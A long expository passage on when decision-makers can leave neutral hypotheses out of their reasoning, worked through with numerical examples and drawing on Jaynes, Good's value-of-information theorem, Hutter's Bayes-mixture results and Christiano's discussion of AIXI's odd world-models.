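She could make a different mistake by never updating the fair coin's weight of 0.9. Suppose the next four tosses are all heads, so she has seen seven heads and one tail. The fair coin's weight is now only about 0.63, and the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.61, which makes the ticket worth buying at 0.60. If she combines the old weight of 0.9 for the fair coin with her updated weights for the biased coins, she gets a probability of 0.53 and turns the ticket down.

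So when she leaves the fair coin out of her guesses, she must still be able to work out its current weight. She only needs to write down the prior of 0.9 and keep a count of the heads and tails until somebody offers her a ticket. *The (Boltzmann) Brain-In-A-Jar* calls its rule a "pruning heuristic". The name fits as long as she prunes again from the full set of hypotheses at every choice, but it could wrongly suggest that a hypothesis is gone for good once pruned.

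A hypothesis that doesn't give definite probabilities for the evidence, such as "None of the hypotheses on my list is true", is harder to bring back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the likelihood of the evidence under such a hypothesis can almost never be calculated, so nobody can keep its weight exactly up to date. But leaving a hypothesis out can only raise the probabilities of the others, so any that still look improbable are improbable. In the coin example, 20% heads has a posterior of 0.06 without the fair coin, so its true posterior must be 0.06 or less. A hypothesis that looks probable may not be, because its posterior is also only an upper limit. Without the fair coin, 80% heads has a posterior of 0.94, but its true posterior is 0.08.

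*Elementary Hypothesis Testing*, a chapter of the physicist E. T. Jaynes's book *Probability Theory*, shows how large this gap can get. A factory has eleven machines that make widgets. Ten of them make one defective widget in six, and the eleventh makes one in three. An inspector tests fifty widgets from a box made by one of the machines, without knowing which, and all fifty are defective. If one in six and one in three are the only possible defect rates, the odds that the box came from the worse machine are about a hundred trillion to one. Jaynes expects anyone with common sense to reject this conclusion, since nobody who had just seen fifty defective widgets in a row would believe that only a third of the widgets in the box were defective.

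Jaynes then adds the hypothesis that something has gone badly wrong with the machine and 99% of its widgets are defective, and gives it a prior of one in a million. At first this makes practically no difference. After ten defective widgets in a row, the new hypothesis has a posterior of about 37%, and after eleven it is more likely than not. He compares it to a fire extinguisher, kept in reserve until it is needed.

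The inspector compared the two original hypotheses correctly. After fifty defective widgets, the worse machine is a hundred trillion times as likely as one of the better ones, but both hypotheses are almost certainly false. Whether this matters depends on what he has to decide. If he can only accept or reject the box, he should reject it either way. If he could also call an engineer, he would have good reason to call one if the hypothesis he left out were true.

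(Jaynes's extra hypothesis is not neutral. It plays no part at the start only because it is so improbable, and evidence can quickly take that reason away. Evidence can make the fair coin more or less probable too, but this doesn't affect a guess between heads and tails. What can go wrong with leaving out the fair coin is that the choice changes.)

### Mixtures that stop being neutral

The hypothesis that a coin is fair stays neutral for guessing no matter how many tosses a person has seen, because earlier tosses of a fair coin have no bearing on the next one. Other hypotheses are neutral at first but stop being neutral as evidence comes in, even though the options remain the same.

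Consider just the two biased coins, with equal weights. For the first guess, the probability of heads is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so the mixture is neutral. This is like the train where the labels have fallen off the buttons. But now suppose that the first toss is heads. The weights change to 0.8 for the coin that favours heads and 0.2 for the one that favours tails, and the probability of a second head is

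0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

By symmetry, if the first toss is tails, the second is tails with probability 0.68. The mixture is no longer neutral, because guessing that the second toss will repeat the first wins with probability 0.68, while guessing the opposite wins with probability 0.32.

Suppose the fair coin is now put back in with its weight of 0.9. Before the first toss, she could delete the two biased coins because together they are neutral. She would then be certain that the coin is fair and see no reason to prefer either side on any later guess. If she had only set the pair aside, she would bring it back after the first toss and guess the first outcome again, winning with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.518. The advantage is small because she thinks the coin is probably fair. But if it is biased, she can eventually win about 80% of her guesses by always choosing the side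 that has come up more often, and she gives that up by deleting the pair.

A mixture behaves like this because evidence changes the weights inside it. In Jaynes's widget example, the alternative to the badly broken machine is a mixture of the two kinds of ordinary machine. The first defective widget multiplies the odds in favour of the broken machine by about 5.4. Later ones multiply the odds by only about 3, because by then most of the mixture's weight has moved to the ordinary machine that makes more defective widgets. *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* shows that when there are more than two hypotheses, one can't normally give each observation a fixed value as evidence for or against a hypothesis and add these values up, because an observation's value depends on what one has already seen.

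A single hypothesis can stop being neutral in the same way. Suppose someone believes the first toss is fair and every later toss will match it. She has no other hypotheses to reweigh, but this one is neutral for the first guess and tells her exactly what to guess from then on. One could also describe the even mixture of biased coins as a single hypothesis, on which somebody picks one of the two coins at random and keeps tossing it. However she describes the hypothesis, the test is whether it is still neutral after each thing she might see.

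### Where does updating itself come from?

So far, updating by Bayes' rule and leaving out neutral hypotheses have been separate steps. In *Coherence of Distributed Decisions With Different Inputs Implies Conditioning*, a short, dense forum post, John Wentworth derives updating from leaving out neutral hypotheses. He argues that a person who conditions on an observation is leaving out the worlds that her choice can't affect.

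He starts from someone who doesn't know which world she is in, and whose choices are Pareto-optimal across the possible worlds, meaning that she couldn't do better in one world without doing worse in another. If her options include choosing at random between other options, a standard result in economics gives each world x a weight P(x) such that her choices maximise the weighted sum of her utilities. If the weights add up to 1, one can treat them as probabilities, though they need not be sensible ones.

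Before she observes anything, she draws up a table with an action for every observation she might make. Write f(x) for what she would observe in world x, and A(o) for the table's entry for observation o. She wants to make this sum as large as possible:

Σ P(x) × U(A(f(x)), x), summed over all worlds x

Suppose she is now filling in the entry for one particular observation o. The worlds in which she would observe something else make use of other entries in the table, so their part of the sum is the same whatever she writes here. It drops out, just as wc dropped out in the proof for a single choice. What remains is

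Σ P(x) × U(A(o), x), summed over the worlds where f(x) = o

This equals the probability of observing o times the expected utility of A(o) given o. That probability is positive and doesn't depend on her action, so she can ignore it too. The best entry is the action with the highest expected utility given o, which is the action she would have chosen by updating on o first.

Suppose the coin is one of the two biased ones, which she weights equally, and she is deciding what to guess for the second toss if the first is heads. The coin favours heads and lands heads first with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. It favours tails and lands heads first with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. She ignores the cases where the first toss is tails. Guessing heads then contributes 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.34 to her total, and guessing tails contributes 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.16, so she can see that heads is better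 without using Bayes' rule. If she wants probabilities, she divides both numbers by 0.5, the chance that the first toss is heads, and gets 0.68 and 0.32 as before. A companion post, *Distributed Decisions*, calls this last step "free" because it never changes which action is best.

The companion post applies the argument to people who act together without sharing what they know. In its example, some friends want to watch a particular film. One looks for it on Netflix while another searches a pile of DVDs, doesn't find it, and then checks Netflix too, not knowing that his friend has already tried. The group isn't updating a single set of beliefs, or it wouldn't have checked Netflix twice. But each friend can still choose the best action given what he knows, which means ignoring the worlds that his own information rules out.

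This example also shows the difference between setting worlds aside and deleting them. In the comments on Wentworth's post, a reader asks why the argument needs more than one decision. Part of the answer is that someone who makes only one observation could start out considering only the worlds that fit it, and nobody could tell from her behaviour. This no longer works when there are several decisions based on different information. The worlds where the film is on Netflix are irrelevant to the friend who has just looked there, but the friend with the DVDs still needs them, since they are his only reason to look on Netflix. If the group deleted those worlds for the first friend's decision, it would get the second friend's decision wrong.

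The derivation assumes that her utilities combine across worlds as a weighted sum. Campbell-Moore and Salow note that attempts to justify updating by its accuracy also assume classical expected utility theory, which many philosophers consider too restrictive about risk. The derivation also assumes that what she does after one observation doesn't affect how well she does in worlds where she observes something else. This second assumption fails if, for example, someone has predicted what she would do after seeing heads and pays her according to that prediction when the coin lands tails. Wentworth thinks a different decision theory could handle such cases.

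His argument still works if what a person observes depends on what she did earlier. But it shows only that each entry in the best table is the best one given all the others, and a table can have this property without being the best. Suppose two friends who can't reach each other have agreed to meet at a cinema, but the town has two and they didn't say which. If each expects the other to go to the worse cinema, each does best by going there too, although both would prefer to meet at the better one.

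## What changes when today's action affects what can be learned and done later?

Each of the two friends picked the best cinema given where he expected the other to go, and neither compared the possible pairs of choices. One person can make the same mistake with her own later choices. What she does today may determine what she learns and can do later, so an action can look as good as any other only because it would go well with a later action that she won't take.

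She can avoid this by comparing whole policies. A hypothesis is **policy-neutral** if every available policy has the same finite expected utility under it. She can leave out such a hypothesis for the same reason as in a single choice, and it stays neutral whatever she observes later. But policy-neutrality is a much stricter condition than neutrality for the next action.

*Efficient Methods for Near-Optimal Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Dimitrakakis, 2010) contrasts two situations. In the simpler one, a person collects a fixed set of data and then makes one decision. In the other, each decision affects the environment and the data still to come, so she has to explore to find out how the environment works, but not so much that she does badly in the meantime. Researchers call this the exploration-exploitation trade-off.

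### Comparing whole policies

Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* describes such problems in a very general way. An agent alternates between acting and observing for a fixed number of rounds, and each observation can depend on the whole history up to that point. Each observation includes a reward, and the value of a policy under a hypothesis is the expected sum of the rewards.

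The definitions also work if utility depends on the complete history in some other way. Writing V for the value of a policy p, and z for a complete history, we have

V(p | h) = Σ P(z | p, h) × U(z), summed over the complete histories z

V(p) = Σ w(h) × V(p | h), summed over the hypotheses h

The second line is a theorem of Hutter's. Once the policy is fixed, the mixture's probability for each complete history is the weighted sum of the hypotheses' probabilities for it, so the mixture's expected utility is the same weighted sum of their expected utilities. The policy p must be the same in every term because the agent can't follow one policy if h is true and another if k is true, unless it can learn from its observations which is true.

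The proof that a policy-neutral hypothesis N can be dropped is the same as before, with policies in place of actions. If N has weight w and every policy has the same value c under N, then N contributes wc to the value of every policy. This term cancels when we subtract one policy's value from another's, so dropping N leaves the ranking of the policies the same as long as w is below 1.

Suppose a visitor is spending ten evenings in a town. Dinner at her hotel is worth 5 to her. She has never been to the restaurant next door, which serves the same meal every evening. She considers going once and returning only if the meal is better than the hotel's.

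| The meal next door is worth | Weight | Gain from trying it on the first evening |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.09 | −3 |

If the meal is excellent, she gains 3 on each of the ten evenings, and if it is bad, she loses 3 once. On average she gains 0.01 × 30 − 0.09 × 3 = 0.03, so she should try it. The hypothesis that the two meals are equally good is policy-neutral, because under it every way of dividing ten evenings between the two places is worth 50. If she leaves it out, the other two weights become 0.1 and 0.9, and the average gain becomes 0.3, which is ten times as large but still positive.

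She would break even by trying the restaurant if she stayed nine evenings, and on a shorter stay she should eat at the hotel every evening. The break-even point doesn't depend on the weight of the neutral hypothesis, so she can decide how much to explore without knowing how likely it is that exploring is pointless.

### Why it stays neutral

A policy-neutral hypothesis stays neutral after the visitor has made some observations, as long as it gives those observations a probability above zero.

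To prove this, suppose that N stops being neutral after some history z. There are then two ways of carrying on from z, call them a and b, with different expected utilities under N. Take a complete policy that chooses the same actions as in z for as long as the observations match those in z, and make two copies of it. After z, the first copy carries on with a and the second with b. Everywhere else the copies are identical. If P is the probability under N of the observations in z, given the actions in z, then

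V(first copy | N) − V(second copy | N) = P × (utility expected from a after z − utility expected from b after z)

P is positive because N allows z, and the difference in brackets is not zero. The two copies therefore have different values under N, so N is not policy-neutral.

The proof assumes that both copies are available, so she must be able to decide what to do after z without changing what she does elsewhere. The proof allows c to change. If, under N, a lottery ticket she already owns will pay either 0 or 100 with equal chances, then every policy is worth 50 before the draw. After the draw, the policies are all worth 0 or all worth 100, so she still has nothing to choose between.

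The even mixture of two biased coins, which was neutral for the first guess but not the second, is no exception because it was never policy-neutral. Someone who plans two guesses can expect 0.5 + 0.68 = 1.18 correct ones if she repeats the first outcome on the second guess, but only 0.82 if she guesses the opposite.

She can also go on updating without N. When her actions affect what she sees, the likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to her observations, given the actions she took. Hutter defines posterior weights using these likelihoods and shows that, after any history, the value of continuing with a policy is again a sum weighted by those posteriors. The posterior odds between the other hypotheses still don't depend on N. So she will make the same choices whether she leaves N out once and makes a complete plan or leaves it out each time she acts.

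Updating without N works except when the evidence is impossible under every remaining hypothesis. This happens to the visitor if she leaves out the hypothesis of an equally good meal and then eats such a meal. She can't update, because the meal was impossible under both of her other hypotheses. But the only hypothesis consistent with the meal is the one she left out, and it is policy-neutral, so it doesn't matter where she eats for the rest of her stay.

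One might still worry that a large weight on N makes her perform badly if N is false. A bound of Hutter's at first seems to support this. Suppose some policy falls short of the best possible value by Δ(k) under each hypothesis k. Then, if h is true, the policy with the highest value under the mixture falls short of the best possible value by at most

(Σ w(k) × Δ(k)) ÷ w(h), summed over the hypotheses k

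A large weight on N doesn't weaken this guarantee, even though it makes every other hypothesis improbable and dividing by a small w(h) generally gives a weak guarantee. Every policy is optimal under a policy-neutral hypothesis, so N's term in the sum is zero. The remaining terms contain only ratios between the other weights, which N doesn't affect.

For the visitor, the policy of trying the restaurant on the first evening falls short only if the meal is bad, and then by 3. If the meal is excellent, the bound is therefore 0.09 × 3 ÷ 0.01 = 27. Leaving out the equally good meal gives the same bound, 0.9 × 3 ÷ 0.1 = 27. Eating at the hotel every evening falls short by 30 if the meal is excellent, so it can't be the best policy, whether or not the equally good meal is included.

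### Why checking the next action is not enough

Checking only the actions available now would be much easier, but it can give the wrong answer. A natural check is to work out, for each action, how well one could do under the hypothesis by taking that action and then acting as well as possible. If the results are all the same, the hypothesis seems to make no difference to the present choice.

Suppose someone must take either a brass key or a steel key, and then has time to try one of two doors. She learns nothing before choosing the door. Under hypothesis H, the brass key opens the left door, the steel key opens the right one, and each door has a prize worth 10 behind it. Under hypothesis G, either key opens either door, the left door has a prize worth 12 behind it, the right door has nothing, and the steel key is itself worth 1. She gives each hypothesis a weight of one half.

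| Policy | H | G | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brass key, left door | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Brass key, right door | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steel key, left door | 0 | 13 | 6.5 |
| Steel key, right door | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |

She should take the brass key and go left. Under H she can get 10 with either key, so H seems neutral between them. But if she therefore leaves H out, she takes the steel key for the extra 1. She still goes left, and her expected utility is 6.5 instead of 11.

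H is not policy-neutral, because the four policies' scores under it range from 0 to 10. Two policies score 10, one by taking the steel key and going right, the other by taking the brass key and going left. Going right is a bad idea if G is true, and she doesn't know which hypothesis is true. With the brass key, she can go left under either hypothesis. The check evaluated the steel key under H as if she would know that H was true by the time she reached the doors.

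Setting H aside for the first choice and bringing it back for the second doesn't help here, because taking the steel key first rules out the 11. Once she holds that key, she can choose only between 6.5 and 5.5, however carefully she considers the doors. In the guessing game with coins, it was enough to remember the weight of the fair coin and bring it back when the ticket seller appeared.

Hutter proves a general fact that explains what went wrong. A fixed policy's value under the mixture equals the weighted sum of its values under each hypothesis, but the best achievable value is at most the weighted sum of the best values under each hypothesis, because each hypothesis may have a different best policy. With the steel key she could get 10 under H and 13 under G, an average of 11.5, but no single policy achieves both. With the brass key the corresponding average is 11, and going left achieves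 it.

If she learned which hypothesis was true before she reached the doors, she could get the full 11.5 with the steel key by going right under H and left under G. The steel key would then be the better choice, and she would have been right to ignore H when she picked it. So the simple check is safe if she learns the truth about all the hypotheses before her next choice, but unsafe if she has to keep acting without knowing it.

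A better check would compare the keys under H using the doors she would really go through. She would go left with either key, so H gives 10 for brass and 0 for steel, and it therefore matters. But her later choice may itself depend on H. Suppose H has a weight of 60%. With the steel key she would now go right, because that is worth 6.4 and going left is worth 5.2. Both keys then lead to 10 under H, so the improved check treats H as making no difference. But if she leaves H out, she plans to go left with the steel key, values that at 13 under G, and takes the steel key. She could safely leave H out only if she kept her later choices fixed, and she needs H's weight to know what those choices are.

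A policy-neutral hypothesis avoids this circle because all later choices are equally good under it. One can test for policy-neutrality by comparing the values of the best and worst policies under the hypothesis. Hutter's formula for the best value averages over observations and maximizes over actions, in the order in which they occur. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the worst value, and the hypothesis is policy-neutral if the two values are equal and finite. This calculation can be long, but sometimes the answer is obvious without it, as with two identical meals.

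### What is a test worth?

Dropping a seemingly neutral hypothesis most easily goes wrong when people can choose whether to gather more evidence, as they often can. Suppose a person can take one of two boxes. Under hypothesis A, the left box contains 100 and the right one is empty. Under B, the contents are swapped, and under N, both boxes contain 50. A and B each have a weight of 0.05, and N has a weight of 0.9. Before choosing, she can buy a test that tells A from B.

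| Policy | A | B | N | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the left box without testing | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Test for free, then take the better box | 100 | 100 | 50 | 55 |
| Test for 20, then take the better box | 80 | 80 | 30 | 35 |

The test is worth up to 5 to her. If she leaves out N, she values the first two policies at 50 and 100 and the test at up to 50, so she would pay 20 for it and lose 15 on average.

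N is neutral between the boxes before and after the test, but it counts against buying the test, because the buyer pays the price even if N is true. In general, if N is neutral apart from the price, leaving it out makes a test look 1 ÷ (1 − w) times as valuable as it is, which here is ten times. The error grows as N becomes more probable. A person who thinks she is unlikely to find out anything that helps her, but ignores this because it "makes no difference", will spend far too much on research.

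If she pays nothing under N, she can safely leave N out. Suppose the passenger on the runaway train can buy a wiring diagram from the conductor and doesn't care who inherits her money. If the buttons are fake, she is about to die, so the purchase costs her nothing. She should then decide whether to buy the diagram as if the buttons worked. In the example with the boxes, a test for which she pays 20 only under A or B gives her 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 50 = 53, so buying it is better than choosing blind. The test is worth buying at any price below 50, which is the same limit she gets when she leaves N out.

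The same diagram may reduce her utility under N in another way. Reading it takes time that she could spend calling her family, if there is a telephone on board. The relevant loss is the utility she gives up under N.

The visitor risked a bad meal to run her experiment, but under the hypothesis that the two meals are equally good, she lost nothing.

### Free information

If the test is free, N doesn't affect whether to take it. This follows from a theorem that the British statistician I. J. Good published in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). He showed that a person who maximises expected utility never lowers it by looking at free evidence before she chooses.

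Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised in 1957. Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Ayer was attacking the view that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. On this view, a horse's chance of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it and its chance given everything we know are two different numbers, both correct. Ayer asked why we should prefer to bet on the second. Good replied that we can expect to do at least as well, and often better, by using more evidence.

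His proof compares doing the same sums in two different orders. Suppose the test on the boxes lights lamp A or lamp B. The test is always right when A or B is true, and if N is true, it is equally likely to light either lamp. Each cell below gives what a box contributes to her expected utility when that lamp comes on. For example, the left box and lamp A contribute 0.05 × 100 + 0.45 × 50 = 27.5.

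| | Lamp A | Lamp B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left box | 27.5 | 22.5 | 50 |
| Right box | 22.5 | 27.5 | 50 |
| Best in each column | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55 |

If she chooses before the test, she has to pick one row, and the best row adds up to 50. If she chooses afterwards, she can pick the best cell in each column, and those cells add up to 55. The theorem is that picking the best cell in each column can never give less than picking the best row, whatever the numbers are. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, adds that the gain is above zero whenever the evidence has some probability of affecting her decision.

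N contributes 0.45 × 50 = 22.5 to every cell. Without it, the rows would be (5, 0) and (0, 5), and she would compare 5 without the test to 10 with it. So she gains 5 from the test whether or not N is in the table, provided she doesn't renormalise the other weights. N therefore doesn't affect whether *free* evidence is worth having. She needs to know how much weight the other hypotheses really have only when she compares the gain with a price.

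Ayer asked about evidence a person already has, whereas Good's theorem is about evidence she could still collect. According to Torsell, Good replied that existing evidence is a kind of record, and that consulting it counts as an observation. The same reasoning supports keeping a record of the evidence about a hypothesis one has set aside. If looking up the hypothesis's current weight takes no time or effort, doing so can't hurt before deciding whether to ignore the hypothesis again.

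Others had found the theorem before Good. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote a version in the 1920s, in two unpublished pages that Skyrms later discovered, and Savage proved one in 1954. Torsell points to a neglected 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, which makes a closely related argument about a series of bets.

### When looking makes things worse

Some conditions of Good's theorem affect when a hypothesis can be left out. Good assumes that looking changes only what the person knows. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with a film in which the comedian Lou Costello has to keep a match dry. Costello lights the match to check that it is dry, so he can't light it again when he needs it.

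Learning more before choosing can also appear to leave someone worse off, even when nothing physical changes. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a blog post, describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She prefers the novel for its suspense, but if she first reads a plot summary that reveals the villain, she will prefer the biography. Suppose the novel is worth 10 to her, the biography 6, and the novel with a known villain 2. Reading the summary leaves her with 6 instead of 10.

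For a mystery reader, "the butler did it" and "the vicar did it" give the same values to all her policies, so she gains nothing by finding out which is true, and she loses the suspense. According to the post, a person who learns the villain's identity also learns that she *knows* it, and this second piece of knowledge spoils the book. Comparing whole policies solves the problem, because "read the summary, then choose" and "choose without reading it" are different policies, and their values take the lost suspense into account.

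Good also assumes that the agent is certain she will respond sensibly to what she sees. Skyrms gives the example of a compulsive loser, who updates correctly and then picks the worst act. He also imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in her brain that will make her update on the opposite of what she observes. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that ordinary people have good reasons to be unsure how they will update, and that someone who is unsure can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information.

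If she fears that she will misread the test on the boxes, she should evaluate the policy she expects to follow, not the ideal one. Suppose she has a 70% chance of mixing up the lamps. She would then take the full box only 30% of the time under A or B, and testing would be worth 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 50 = 48, which is less than the 50 she gets by choosing blind. If she leaves N out, she compares 30 with 50 and still finds that choosing blind is better. When the test is free, N is policy-neutral even if foolish policies are included. She can therefore drop N without trusting her later self, but she needs that trust to rely on Good's theorem.

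The theorem also assumes that she assigns an exact probability to everything. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem doesn't hold for people with imprecise beliefs, under the plausible theories of how such people should decide. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld had already discussed this limit of Good's result in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008).

Good's theorem still holds for her if the only thing she can't put a number on is the weight of a policy-neutral hypothesis, because every weight below 100% ranks her policies the same way. If she is also unsure about the odds between A and B, which box is best may depend on the odds she uses, and leaving out N won't settle that.

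### Small differences over many steps

Few hypotheses are exactly policy-neutral, since nearly everything a person does takes some time or effort. For a single choice, the loss from leaving out a nearly neutral hypothesis is at most its weight times the gap between the best and worst actions under it. By the same argument, the loss from leaving N out of a comparison of policies is at most wD, where w is N's weight and D is the gap between the best and worst policies under N. In the example with the keys, w is 0.5 and D is 10, so the bound is 5, and the actual loss was 4.5. For the test that costs 20, the bound is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the loss was 15.

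A theorem of Hutter's also describes this trade-off. Under some hypotheses, a policy may do better than the one that is best for the mixture, but its weighted gains there can't exceed its weighted losses under the rest. Choosing the steel key and the left door does better than the best policy by 1 if G is true and worse by 10 if H is true. Each hypothesis has weight 0.5, so the weighted gain is 0.5 and the weighted loss is 5.

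D can be much larger than the difference in any single step. Suppose the visitor's restaurant is across a busy road instead of next door, and crossing takes 0.1 off the value of each dinner she eats there. This is a tiny part of a dinner's value, but if the meals are equally good, she can lose anything from 0 to 1 over ten evenings, depending on how often she crosses. The hypothesis is now only nearly policy-neutral, with D = 1, and the bound is 0.9.

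If she considers all three possibilities, she should now stay at the hotel. Visiting once to find out about the food gains her 29 if the meal is excellent (probability 0.01), loses her 3.1 if it is bad (0.09), and loses her 0.1 if it is the same as the hotel's (0.9), for an average loss of 0.079. If she leaves out the possibility that the meals are equally good, the probabilities of an excellent and a bad meal become 0.1 and 0.9. She then expects to gain 0.1 × 29 − 0.9 × 3.1 = 0.11, so she crosses the road.

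Her loss depends on what she does next. She will probably find that the meal is worth exactly 5, which neither of her remaining hypotheses allowed. If she then brings back the hypothesis she left out, she returns to the hotel and has lost only 0.079 on average. If she doesn't, she has no guidance and might cross the road every evening. Her average loss would then be 0.889, close to the bound. When the two meals were next door, it didn't matter what she did after this surprise, but now a small loss recurs every evening.

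More generally, if her actions under N can change the utility of any one step by at most d, then D is at most d times the number of steps. A daily effort worth 0.01 adds up to 100 over ten thousand days, so a long plan must be much closer to neutral at each step than a single choice. If each step counts for only a fraction γ as much as the one before, D is at most d ÷ (1 − γ), however long the plan is. With γ = 0.99, that is 100 times d. These limits don't help with an action that permanently closes off most of her later options, since its whole effect can come from one step.

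The weight in the bound is N's weight when she makes the plan, even though N may become much more probable later. Suppose it starts at 0.1. If evidence raises it to 0.9, she could lose up to 0.9 times the remaining gap by continuing without N. But she should expect evidence that strong at most one time in nine, because her possible posterior weights for N must average out to 0.1. One ninth of 0.9 is 0.1, so the original bound already allows for this. That bound only limits her average loss over the evidence she might see, so if she does see such evidence, she should recalculate it with the new weight and, if it is too high, put N back before she takes the next step.

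## What decides when almost all the probability has been set aside?

If a neutral hypothesis has a probability of 99.9%, the choice depends on how the remaining 0.1% is divided among the other hypotheses, and few people have thought carefully about how to divide it.

### Small weights and small errors

Suppose the passenger on the runaway train gives a weight of 0.999 to fake buttons, 0.0006 to correct wiring and 0.0004 to swapped wiring. As before, a safe landing has utility 100, going over the cliff 0 and self-destruction −10. Leaving out the fake-buttons hypothesis and renormalising raises the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4.

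| Action | Expected utility with fake buttons included | Expected utility without them |
|---|---|---|
| "Eject" | 0.056 | 56 |
| "Self-destruct" | 0.034 | 34 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Renormalising makes the two small weights look a thousand times bigger, but it gives them no more influence. "Eject" was already ahead because 0.0006 is more than 0.0004.

Tiny errors in the small weights therefore matter. If the right weights are 0.0004 for correct wiring and 0.0006 for swapped wiring, and she reverses them, an error of 0.0002 in each makes her press the wrong button. Few people can tell such numbers apart by asking themselves how confident they feel. It is easier to estimate how likely the wiring is to be correct *if* the buttons work, because the answer is an ordinary probability like 60%.

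She also has to be careful about possibilities she would normally dismiss. Suppose she assigns a probability of one in 10,000 to "eject" setting off explosives under a crowded station, an outcome with utility −1,000, and takes that probability from the hypothesis that the buttons are fake. This lowers the score of "eject" by 0.1, to −0.044, and makes "self-destruct" the best action. If she had been sure that the buttons worked, and had split her confidence 60 to 40 between the two kinds of wiring, the same chance would have lowered the score of "eject" from 56 to about 55.9, and she could have ignored it.

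A person who ignores every possibility less likely than one in a thousand would consider only the possibility that the buttons are fake, which gives her no reason to press anything. A probability of one in 10,000 is small, but it is about a tenth of the probability that affects her choice.

### Christiano's three models

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes an extreme case of this in the forum post *AIXI and Existential Despair*. AIXI is an agent that Marcus Hutter first described in 2000 as an ideal of intelligent behaviour. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines it. In each round, AIXI takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are programs that could be producing these observations and rewards in response to its actions. It follows the policy with the highest expected total reward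 under the mixture of all these hypotheses, with later rewards discounted.

In the standard version, simpler hypotheses get more weight. A hypothesis's complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, and each extra bit halves its weight. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so anything people build can only approximate it.

Christiano imagines an approximate version, A, running on a computer inside an indestructible box. An input wire brings A its observations and rewards, and an output wire carries its actions to the outside world. The universe follows simple laws that A can work out. The computer is part of that universe, so those laws also determine what A computes and what signal appears on the output wire. A could describe its situation in at least three ways.

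| Model | What A's outputs do | Extra length compared with Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | They drive the output wire, and physics governs everything else | about 10,000 bits |
| Model 2 | Nothing, because physics governs everything, including the output wire | none |
| Model 3 | Nothing, except that one particular string of 19 bits brings a large reward | perhaps 300 bits |

(The figure of 300 bits is only an illustration. Christiano doesn't give one.)

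Models 1 and 2 both predict A's observations perfectly, because the signal that physics puts on the wire is the same as the output A chooses. But Model 1 has to specify where and how A's outputs override physics, and Christiano thinks 10,000 bits is an optimistic estimate of what this takes. Model 2 therefore starts out 2^10,000 times as probable as Model 1. Further evidence doesn't change this ratio, since both models give the same probabilities to everything A sees.

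If Model 2 is true, A receives the same rewards whatever it outputs, so Model 2 is policy-neutral. Christiano recognizes that Model 2 therefore doesn't affect A's choice, and considers whether A might behave as if Model 1 were true. He thinks this is unlikely because many models fall between the two in complexity. He gives Model 3 as a deliberately silly example. With the figure of 300 bits, Model 3 is 2^9,700 times as probable as Model 1. Because rewards are bounded, no gain under Model 1 can make up for that difference.

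A would therefore output the 19-bit string, see that no special reward follows, and move on to a model with a different string. It would never run out of these models, because even one with a string several thousand bits long is more probable than Model 1, and there are far more such strings than A could ever try. Christiano adds that A wouldn't behave exactly like this, because other odd models would affect its choices in more complicated ways. He expects the result to be "almost certainly very arbitrary".

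One commenter asks why Model 2's probability matters, since it has no effect on what A does, and suggests allowing only programs that respond to A's outputs. The commenter is right that removing Model 2 doesn't change what A does. But the restriction would keep Model 3, which responds to A's outputs and is still far more probable than Model 1. Model 2's high probability is a warning sign, not the cause of the problem. If describing A's control of the wire takes 10,000 bits, Model 1 is less probable than both Model 2 and every odd model that adds only a few hundred bits to Model 2.

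### Do the odd models cancel?

Another commenter argues that models like Model 3 should cancel in pairs. For every model that adds some amount to A's reward after a certain string, another subtracts the same amount after the same string. If the two are equally complicated, they have equal weights, and A can't tell them apart until it outputs the string. Model 1 also has an opposite, in which the wire carries the reverse of each output, but A can rule that model out because its predictions about what A observes are false. If all the pairs of strange models cancel, A's choice depends on Model 1.

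The distant effects of helping the old lady across the road cancelled in the same way, but here the balance has to be far more exact. If the program for subtracting is one bit longer than the program for adding, the model with the penalty has half the weight of the model with the bonus, and half the bonus is left over. That remainder still has 2^9,699 times the weight of Model 1. The definition of AIXI doesn't guarantee that two mirror-image programs have exactly the same length, and in most programming languages some pairs would differ.

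The limits on rewards also prevent some pairs from forming. If A normally receives 0.9 per round, a model can subtract 0.5 from that, but no model can add 0.5, because the maximum is 1. The largest bonus is 0.1 and the largest penalty is 0.9, so if the two have equal weight, A has a reason to avoid the string. If A normally receives 0.2, the largest bonus is 0.8 and the largest penalty is 0.2, so equal weights give A a reason to output the string.

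Christiano allows that the odd models might cancel and "add up to normality", but finds this "outlandishly unlikely". Even complete cancellation need not lead to normal behaviour. Leike and Hutter prove that if AIXI maximises reward over only a fixed number of rounds, there is a choice of programming language that makes all its policies exactly equally good. In this language, every program begins with a key that scrambles the actions before the rest of the program receives them, and all the keys are equally probable. It is as if somebody reshuffled the labels on the passenger's buttons before every press, so she could never learn which was which. All of AIXI's predictions about the effects of its actions then cancel, including the sensible ones, and its behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter point out that the construction is artificial, since even the shortest program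 has to be longer than the number of rounds.

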